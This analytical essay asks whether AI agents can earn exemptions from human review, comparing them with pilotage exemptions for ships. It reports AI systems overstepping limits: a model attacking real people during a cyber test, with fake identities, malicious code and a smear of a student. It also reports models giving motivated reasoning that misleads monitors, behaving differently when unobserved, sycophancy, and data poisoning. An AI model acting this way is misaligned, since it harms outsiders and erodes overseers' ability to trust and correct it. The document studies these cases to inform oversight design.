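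A firm can do something similar by keeping a fixed set of old invoices and running the agent on them every month, alongside a sample of live payments:

| Fixed invoices | Live payments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Worse | The work has changed |
| Worse | Worse | The agent has changed, and perhaps the work too |
| Worse | Same as before | The agent has changed, but current work does not yet show it |

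### Three rules for one upgrade

Suppose the invoice agent's current model makes 10 errors a year in 20,000 payments, and a new version would make only six. Four of those six would be payments on the office coffee machine's lease, which costs €480 a year in quarterly instalments of €120. Each invoice shows both figures. The current model pays the €120 instalment, but the new version would pay €480 every quarter, which is under the firm's €500 limit.

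The strictest rule is to restart the record after every change. The bookkeeper checks every payment until the new version has made 2,400 without an error, so the firm must either give up the exemption for six weeks or stay on the old version. The fault with the quarterly invoice can still go undiscovered, because that invoice has slightly less than an even chance of arriving in any six weeks. Allowing for its other two errors, the new version has about a 41% chance of passing the trial with this fault undetected.

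A firm could instead carry over part of the record after a regression test, which reruns old cases to check that what used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of such cases whenever the model, instructions or underlying documents change. Here the firm could run last year's 20,000 invoices through the old and new versions with the bank disconnected. The results would differ on 16 invoices at most, so the bookkeeper could examine every difference in a morning and would find all four coffee-machine payments.

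The upgrade would still pass a comparison of total errors, because it made six rather than ten. But a ban on any new mistake would block almost every upgrade. *CASPER* (2026) favours a middle course of comparing groups of related cases. One new error among thousands of ordinary invoices may not matter much, but errors on all four invoices from the same supplier clearly do.

It is less obvious how much of the record should still count after a successful test. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate trust score for each field of work and moves it halfway back to a neutral 0.5 every 30 days. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after a month. A firm could apply the same discount to each new version instead of each month, counting 2,400 old payments as 1,200 and supervising new payments to make up the difference.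 Half is arbitrary, though, and the gaps in the old invoices are a better guide to how long the live trial should last.

The remaining option is to approve a class of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, under a law passed in 2022. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the manufacturer can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes.

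A plan has three parts:

1. A description of each intended change, including whether it will reach every device or only some.
2. A protocol for making and testing the change, with pass marks set beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests deal with those risks.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for updates include a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the update without asking for permission again. If an update fails its pass mark or was not in the plan, the manufacturer will probably need new permission, and releasing it anyway can lead to a court order or seizure of the product.

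The firm's plan might cover a move to the next version of the same model, with the same instructions, tools and memory. It could require the new version to replay last year's invoices without handling any supplier's payments worse, and then go through three weeks of live checks. The new version would fail because of the coffee machine, and the firm would keep the old one. If the firm then fixed the fault by adding an instruction to pay only the amount due, the plan would have to cover that change too, since Anthropic's experience shows that one extra line can do damage elsewhere.

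In this example the plan and the regression test give the same result. The plan's advantage is that whoever grants the exemption approves the test before anyone has seen the new version, so a manager keen to upgrade cannot choose an easier test afterwards.

The FDA's method suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model and knows what it intends to change. A firm that buys a model usually does not know what the developer will change next, so it cannot specify the changes in advance. It can define the results it will accept, but its tests then have to cover everything the developer might have altered.

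Another FDA rule would be easy to apply to AI agents. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one, it must use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. Without a fixed starting point, small losses can add up. If each version makes 10% more errors than the last, five upgrades will raise the error rate by 61%.

### What copies make possible

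A firm that controls its agent's files can store the exact version that earned the exemption, which a port cannot do with a ship's master. The firm can return to that version if an upgrade goes wrong, and test it on cases it has already handled. The same version's answers may still vary a little between runs. When Yu and colleagues ran Gemini models three times on the same cases, the agreement rate varied by less than 0.1 points.

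Replay also lets a firm study rare failures without waiting for them to happen again. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) recreated five past mistakes by coding agents, one of which had wiped a user's unsaved notes. For each, the researcher made two disposable copies of the project, one from just before the fix and one with the fix, to see whether the fix still made a difference. After Arrow's grounding, by contrast, MAIB could only put other mariners on a simulator. The firm could also test the agent on invented invoices, such as a convincing fraud, though a simulated fraud shows only how the agent handles tricks that somebody thought of.

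Copies can build a record together, as Waymo's cars do. A hundred firms the size of this one would collect 2,400 payments in less than half a day. But their agents would share only the model and perhaps the tools, while each firm has its own suppliers, instructions and memory. The pooled record is therefore good evidence of the model's general competence, but weak evidence about a case specific to one firm, such as the coffee machine. Each firm would still need some evidence of its own, much as an officer who adds a sister ship to a certificate may still face a practical test.

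### One flaw in every copy

Copying also means that a fault can appear everywhere at once. If 1,000 ship masters each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on any day, there will be one accident a day on average, and the port can deal with it. If 1,000 copies of an agent share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but there may be no failures for years before all 1,000 fail on the same day.

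In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard test results looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company went ahead. The release took two days, and by that Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It began a full return to the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

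A correction can spread just as fast. OpenAI withdrew the bad version for everyone within days, whereas a port that discovers a bad habit among its PEC holders has to retrain them one by one. But this speed helps only after somebody has noticed the fault. Users began complaining about Claude Code in early March 2026, and Anthropic did not finish fixing the causes until 20 April, partly because three separate changes had affected different users at different times.

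Anthropic now plans to release riskier changes gradually. A company with 100 branches could do the same by upgrading five first and keeping the old version in the rest. The trial has to last long enough to include the less frequent tasks, which means three months for the coffee-machine lease. At the Flash line's current pace, Google would release two or three more versions in that time.

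## Will an agent that behaved well under review behave well without it?

Even if a firm freezes every part of its invoice agent and its invoices never change, the exemption means the bookkeeper stops checking payments before they leave. She approved every payment in the agent's record, so to rely on that record, the firm has to assume that the agent will act the same way without her.

Ports also assume that a master who navigates well under assessment will do so without a pilot. This was wrong for Alfred's master, who passed his assessments but strayed from the planned route when no pilot was watching.

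### What keeps a master careful

A master has a lot to lose on every passage, whether or not anyone is watching. An accident could injure them and everyone else on board, and they could lose their certificate, licence and job.

The law adds to this, because PEC holders sometimes lack the liability limits that protect pilots, according to Artuso and colleagues. The fines they list for pilots range from €26 in Belgium to €30,000 in Slovenia, and a Romanian pilot who knowingly gives a master wrong advice can go to prison for seven years.

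These incentives discourage deliberate risks, but they do less about tiredness or habit. Alfred's master had all of them and still fell asleep.

An agent has no body, career or savings to protect, so any pressure to behave well has to fall on the people who run it. If the firm must pay for the agent's mistakes, its managers have a reason to choose a good agent and keep checking it. It is less clear how far the law makes the firm pay. The Record reports that questions about liability arose after a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test acted against real targets.

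Insurance also influences how the firm behaves. For example, an insurer could refuse cover unless the bank enforces a payment limit. But the insurer would have little loss history to help it price cover for a new agent, and a fully insured firm has less reason to check the agent's work.

Revoking a master's exemption certificate removes a dangerous master, and the prospect of losing it makes others more careful. A firm can remove an agent even more easily, but the prospect of removal affects the agent's conduct only if its training or instructions make it respond. Even then, the threat may not help, because an agent that acts to keep its exemption has a reason to hide mistakes as well as to avoid them.

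The firm therefore depends heavily on what the model tends to do when it could misbehave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers that tendency much harder to test than what a model is able to do.

### What an agent did in July 2026

AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran it 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

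In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts that the agent tried to discredit Demir from another account. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

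The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some of the instructions also contained an error that put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with such instructions. Agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the error does not explain every case. In all, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

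Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

### Why knowing the target was real did not help

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it simply mistook them for characters, that would be fairly reassuring, because better information would fix the mistake.

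Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They restarted the agent from just before it submitted the code, with simulated responses so that nothing reached the real internet. In some replays they edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

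After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

A plain prohibition therefore worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred it. The 3 failures may slightly overstate the problem, since a user would normally put a prohibition in the instructions rather than in the agent's own notes. Still, a firm should write down its prohibitions but not rely on them alone.

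Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Either way, an oral examination like the ones ports give would be weak evidence of how an agent would behave.

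The model's stated reasons were poor too. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing the task may encourage it, though they had no access to the training data.

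Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead a reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four similar incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed this, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. To avoid being misled, the bookkeeper should compare each payment she samples with the order and the bank record before she reads the agent's explanation.

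### Better behaved, or better at recognising a test?

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why some had stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
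| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so its score might drop if the attack became easier. This matters for exemptions because a human check is a practical obstacle too. An invoice agent might never attempt a payment because the bookkeeper would refuse it, or because the payment is wrong. Its record would look the same in both cases until the firm removed the check.

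Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may be better at noticing when their values are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which.

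Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But in its own simulation of the earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is a much smaller improvement than AISI measured, so the size of the change depends heavily on the scenario.

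A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has also found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. At that rate, an agent making 20,000 payments a year might treat about 150 of them as pretend.

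A model's written output is only a rough guide to what it can work out. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted some of those guesses. In another experiment, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed test environment and tried to hide who was running it. OpenClaw still named the institute and inferred who one of the human operators was.

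Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its response.

For the invoice agent, this weakens the evidence from replaying old invoices with the bank disconnected, since the agent could recognize the test from last year's dates alone. A live trial is better because the suppliers and the money are real. But the agent can still see that each payment is waiting for approval, which will no longer be the case once it is exempt.

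### How much of this carries over to ordinary work?

All these experiments used cybersecurity challenges, where the agent's task was to break into something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear indication of it outside testing. The 60% attack rate in these simulations does not show that an agent that processes invoices would attack suppliers.

On the other hand, Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two limits on its safety case: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may have faults that appear only in certain contexts. Misbehaviour has also occurred outside tests in at least one well-known case. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a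 personal attack on him to make him change his mind, according to Anthropic (2026).

The part most likely to carry over is persistence when an agent has no permitted way to finish its task. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to clear every invoice by Friday, but one supplier is not on the approved list. A good agent would stop and ask. The firm can include tasks like this in its examination, just as Anthropic's own testing now includes a challenge with no permitted solution.

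### Outsiders who wait for the check to go

Even if the agent's conduct never changes, a fraudster gains more by waiting until the exemption begins. They could send small, genuine invoices while the bookkeeper is checking and a false one after she stops. A clean record puts no limit on this risk, because the fraudster deliberately makes the later cases different.

The attack can also come through text that the agent reads, such as an invoice containing hidden instructions. Mythos 5 tried to plant such instructions for other AI systems during the July incident. An attacker could also tamper with the model's training data so that a particular input triggers bad behaviour. Research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that such tampering may be easier than experts had believed. The altered model could process any number of invoices correctly until the attacker sent the trigger.

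Masters face less of this, because tides and sandbanks do not wait for the pilot to leave.

### Checks that continue after the exemption

The bookkeeper can keep checking a random share of payments after they go out, without notice and indefinitely. If the agent can't tell which payments she will check, how it behaves on those is a fair guide to how it behaves on the rest. Orkney's monthly audits of ferry tracks are similar, since they cover passages made without a pilot.

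Sampling is better at finding patterns than single events. If a reviewer checks one payment in twenty, a single fraudulent payment has a 95% chance of escaping review, and if she does catch it, the money has already gone. A fraudster who needs to succeed only once may accept those odds.

Sampling also fails if the agent can predict the review. A check on the last Friday of every month, or a visible flag on the selected payments, would recreate the original problem. The firm should choose payments after the agent has finished with them, in a system the agent cannot read.

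Before granting the exemption, the firm could test whether review affects how the agent behaves. It could tell the agent that a randomly chosen half of its small payments need no approval, while the bookkeeper quietly checks all of them before they go out. If she corrects 3% of each half, the approval step probably makes little difference to the agent's behavior. If she corrects 6% of the half it was told needs no approval and 3% of the other, the record overstates how well the agent will do alone. With 1,200 payments in each half, a gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

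This test works only if the agent acts on what the firm tells it. A model that recognises it is being tested could pass and still behave differently later. GPT-6 Astra's 89% suggests that such tests may become harder to disguise.

### Limits on the damage

The firm can also limit what any single action can do, which helps regardless of the agent's tendencies or who is trying to exploit it. After the July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model does not behave as expected. The bank's payment limit protects the firm in the same way.

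The agent makes 20,000 payments a year, or about 80 each working day, so it could still send out up to €40,000 a day with a €500 limit on each payment. A cap on the daily total, set a little above normal spending, would reduce that.

Neither limit covers harm that does not pass through the bank, such as a confidential file sent to the wrong person. The limits also don't stop an agent from persuading someone with more authority to act for it. Mythos 5 had no power to change the software project it targeted, so it tried to get the maintainer to approve the change. AISI credits human review with helping to stop the worst outcomes, but admits that several were only narrowly avoided.

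## What happens to the human reviewers when checks are removed?

Once the invoice agent is exempt, the bookkeeper has more time for each payment she still checks, but she gets less practice at spotting mistakes. Ports have a similar problem, because they still need skilled pilots for storms, unfamiliar ships and masters who have lost their exemption certificates, even if most ships that call regularly sail without a pilot.

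### Approval without attention

Checking every payment protects the firm only if the bookkeeper examines each one carefully. With the error rates used earlier, about 1.4 in 1,000 overall, she would see about 700 correct payments for every wrong one, and would probably read them less carefully as she went on.

Coding agents show how such checks fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, which spares people from answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the file. The study only examined reports of trouble, so it can't show how often people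 approve everything without harm.

A long run of approvals is poor evidence that a reviewer trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had meant to set.

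Even an attentive reviewer may defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The size of the effect depends on who is checking and how much work a correction takes:

- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the two groups probably differ in other ways too.
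- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they already liked AI.
- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the answer.

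The bookkeeper is an expert doing her own job, so she may start less biased than most of these participants. But these results do not show whether she will stay attentive through thousands of correct payments, which is the main worry here.

Some approvals can be removed without removing all protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed area that limits what the agent can reach. The sandbox protects users only if someone has set its limits correctly. Many products offer a worse alternative to constant prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the alternative was often an automated reviewer that users could barely control.

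### How tired does she have to be?

Reviewer fatigue is a weaker argument for exemption than it seems. Suppose 400 of the agent's 20,000 payments a year go to new suppliers. At the earlier error rates, the agent would get about 20 payments to regular suppliers wrong and 8 to new ones.

| What the bookkeeper does | Payments she checks | Wrong payments that go out |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and catches 95% of errors | 20,000 | 1 |
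| Checks everything and catches half | 20,000 | 14 |
| Checks everything and catches a quarter | 20,000 | 21 |
| Checks only new suppliers and catches 95% | 400 | 20 |

Checking everything stops more errors than carefully checking only new suppliers, even if the reviewer misses half the errors when she checks everything. She would have to miss almost three-quarters of them before the exemption reduced the number that got through.

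The answer changes if some errors cost more than others. If a wrong payment to a new supplier costs ten times as much as a wrong routine payment, perhaps because the firm can rarely get the money back, the exemption reduces losses if her catch rate when checking everything is below about 76%. Exempting routine work therefore helps most when the serious mistakes are concentrated in the cases she still checks. It also saves her 19,600 checks a year, which may justify a few more small errors.

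All this assumes that she becomes alert again when she has fewer payments to check. That is plausible, since one in 50 of the remaining payments would be wrong, but she would come across only 8 errors a year instead of 28.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

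Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to step in when the machine fails. Those failures tend to be the unusual cases that need the most skill.

Agents make review harder because they produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, while their supervisors also have their own work to do. People cope by taking shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that the agent would do what its plan said. Beginners may be worse off because they may never learn the job well enough to notice a mistake.

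Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can produce agents that write more text like that. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case for how the damage could happen than for how large it is. Their evidence includes workers' own accounts of losing concentration, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay is not much like checking an invoice, and brain connectivity does not measure accuracy. They do not estimate how many more errors a reviewer misses after a year of supervising an agent.

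They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they cannot adapt.

If they are right, compulsory approval is a poor way to preserve skill. A pilot guides a ship on every job, so a busy pilot stays in practice. The bookkeeper only reads payments that the agent has already prepared, so she could approve 20,000 a year and still forget how to work out a difficult one herself. An exemption would probably speed up this loss, but keeping compulsory approval would not prevent it. The exemption might even weaken the feedback loop, because a developer would have fewer of her careless approvals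 to train on.

### Who pays for pilots who stay ashore?

Norway's standby pilot service has handled fewer assignments as exemptions have spread. Kystverket's *Høring* (2025), the coastal administration's consultation on its charges, reports that pilots carried out about 44,000 assignments a year in 2010–2014 and 38,000 to 39,000 in 2022–2024. Over roughly the same period, traffic under the pilotage duty grew from around 110,000 voyages a year to more than 120,000, and all the growth was in voyages with a PEC holder. Norwegian pilots still have plenty of practice, but fewer assignments now have to support the service.

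When fewer ships need pilots, the cost of the service falls by a smaller proportion than the work, because the boats, stations and rosters are still needed. In 2026 Kystverket proposed that officers on well-equipped ships under 100 metres could qualify for the whole mainland coast with one representative test. Stortinget's *Innst. 303 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a parliamentary committee report, includes the government's estimates: 5,500 fewer pilot assignments a year, savings of 54 million kroner, and about one extra grounding every three years. The saving is roughly 9,800 kroner per assignment avoided, about a third of the average cost of 29,800. If both figures cover the same costs, somebody would still have to pay the other two-thirds.

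The committee's majority wanted the government to stop the change and carry out a full safety and security review first. Progress Party members argued that pilots are a backup if satellite navigation fails or is jammed. The fisheries minister replied that officers could already make these voyages on a pilotage exemption certificate. That answer is fair for any one voyage, but it does not address how many pilots the coast needs on standby.

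There are several ways to pay for that capacity. In the eleven countries that charged exempted ships nothing in 2012, taxpayers or the ships that still took pilots had to cover the standby cost. Belfast charged exempted ships 20% of the normal fee, and Southampton 25%. Artuso and colleagues suggested that ports may charge exempted ships because any ship might need a pilot in an emergency. They also warned that exemptions could cause financial trouble for the pilot service in a very small port.

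Norway's readiness fee follows this reasoning, but only for larger ships. These are the pilotage charges for one visit, in and out, under the 2026 rates from Kystverket:

| Cargo ship | With a pilot | With a PEC holder |
|---|---|---|
| 13,489 gross tons, to Stavanger | 56,729 kroner | 31,415 kroner |
| 3,500 gross tons, to Bergen | 24,160 kroner | 0 |

The larger ship still pays more than half of the full charge when it sails without a pilot. The smaller one is below the threshold for the readiness fee and pays nothing for the visit. The state is contributing 99.8 million kroner in 2026 to cover ships like this. Ships of up to 20,000 gross tons with a good environmental score also do not pay the fee.

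In 2012 Germany reported that exempted ships paid "pilotage dues" in full. They may not have paid the whole bill, because Germany charges dues for the pilotage service and separate fees for the pilot. For a ship of 10,000 gross tons on the Elbe, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Siebzehnte Verordnung zur Änderung der Lotstarifverordnung* (2025) sets base rates of €1,358 in dues and €909 in pilots' fees. The dues go to the government, and Elbe-Pilot's *Tariffs* compares them to lighthouse dues. If Germany's answer referred only to these dues, its rule was much closer to Norway's than it seemed. The rule may also have changed since 2012.

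A standby service must also train successors. German pilots who trained under a recent reform must contribute part of their fees to train the next generation, but not everyone involved supports the arrangement. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Seelotsgesetzes* (2026), a government bill, warns that there will soon be too little money for training unless the transport ministry sets the contributions itself. The full course takes two years, so a port that runs short of pilots cannot quickly train more.

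### The bill for a reviewer on standby

A firm has to make the same choice about its bookkeeper. Suppose that after the exemption she checks 1,380 payments a year, made up of the 400 to new suppliers and a random one in twenty of the rest. Keeping her available for this costs €10,000.

If the firm charges that cost only to the departments whose payments she checks, they pay about €7.25 per check. Managers then have a reason to seek more exemptions, which would make the remaining checks more expensive. If the firm spreads the cost over all 20,000 payments, as a readiness fee does, the charge is 50 cents per payment, and no department saves money by avoiding her checks.

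In a small firm, the drop in review work may hardly matter, because the reviewer has other work to do. It matters more for a company that employs a team of reviewers who are left idle.

The firm must also plan for the day it withdraws the exemption, when the bookkeeper would go from checking five or six payments a day to checking 80. Norway would need about three times as many pilot assignments if every pilotage exemption certificate became invalid, but ports normally withdraw certificates one at a time. A fault in a widely used AI model could send work back to reviewers in thousands of firms at once, and those firms could not all hire the same temporary staff. Most invoices can wait a few days, but a firm whose agent handles urgent work would need more reviewers in reserve.

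### Keeping reviewers in practice

Waterford's idea of making PEC holders take a pilot after leave and "from time to time" was aimed mainly at tired masters. It would also give pilots regular work on familiar ships and let the port see how exempted officers were performing.

Aberdeen already does something similar when it renews certificates. Port of Aberdeen's *Pilot Exemption Certificate revalidation record* has space for comments from the pilot and the master, and a checklist that includes tugs, bad weather and restricted visibility. MHPA's *Pilotage Exemption Certificate Requirements*, for Milford Haven, include simulator training in emergency response, so some of this practice does not need a real ship.

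A firm could put the agent back under full review for one week every few months, and after any long period without work. The firm's suppliers may have changed in the meantime. Seeing ordinary payments again would be good practice for the bookkeeper, but the week would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when it expects no review.

The bookkeeper also needs to do some of the work herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers practice regularly without AI and record their own decision before they see the agent's. The bookkeeper could work out ten payments a week from the original invoices and then compare her answers with the agent's drafts. This would also let the firm measure her automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes measuring this bias by counting how often people give up a correct answer for the system's wrong one.

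Planted errors become more useful when there are few real ones left to find. If a reviewer starts missing them, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. A bookkeeper who knows that her manager times her reviews may leave each invoice open for longer.

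## What would a workable exemption scheme for AI agents look like, and who could grant it?

A shipowner saves money when one of its masters earns a pilotage exemption certificate, but the harbour authority decides whether to issue it. When a firm exempts its own invoice agent, the same managers can apply for the exemption, judge the evidence and keep the savings.

### Who should decide

A British harbour authority loses pilotage fees with each exemption it grants, which partly offsets the pressure from shipowners to be lenient. A firm deciding whether to exempt its own agent is under pressure to approve, with no comparable loss of income to offset it.

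How much this matters depends on who is harmed by the mistakes. If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the firm loses its own money, and it is entitled to take that risk. It could leave the decision to its finance director or an internal auditor, provided that person's budget does not benefit from the saved work. If the mistakes would harm patients, customers or other road users, the firm could profit from a risk that other people bear, so someone outside the firm should decide.

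An outside examiner can have a conflict of interest too. A company that certifies agents for a fee may lose business if it fails too many of them, because applicants can go to a more lenient competitor. A regulator could prevent this by assigning examiners to applicants.

Whoever grants the exemption also needs to know who will be responsible for the agent's actions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) imagines a user who asks an AI assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties can blame one another, because each might have prevented the purchase. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the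 airline could have asked for human consent.

Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. An exemption certificate could name that party in advance.

### Checks a company cannot waive

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. It requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*).

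The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company could switch from approving all of a high-risk agent's decisions to checking a random sample and still comply. However good the agent's record, the company could not remove people's ability to intervene. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, so an agent given more freedom may need more monitoring to replace the dropped approvals.

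The article requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, but a system cannot earn an exemption by being accurate.

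None of this applies yet. An amending law on EUR-Lex, signed in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

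Companies therefore have little guidance on how to prove that their oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. Showing whether anyone would press a system's stop button in time requires an experiment, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

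The Act generally does not cover high-risk systems in use before those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A new model could well count as such a change, so upgrading an old agent might bring it under Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

EU data protection law sets a separate limit, which the AI Act leaves in force. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would probably cover refusing a loan but not refusing a €40 refund. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even after consenting, the person can demand that a human look at the decision.

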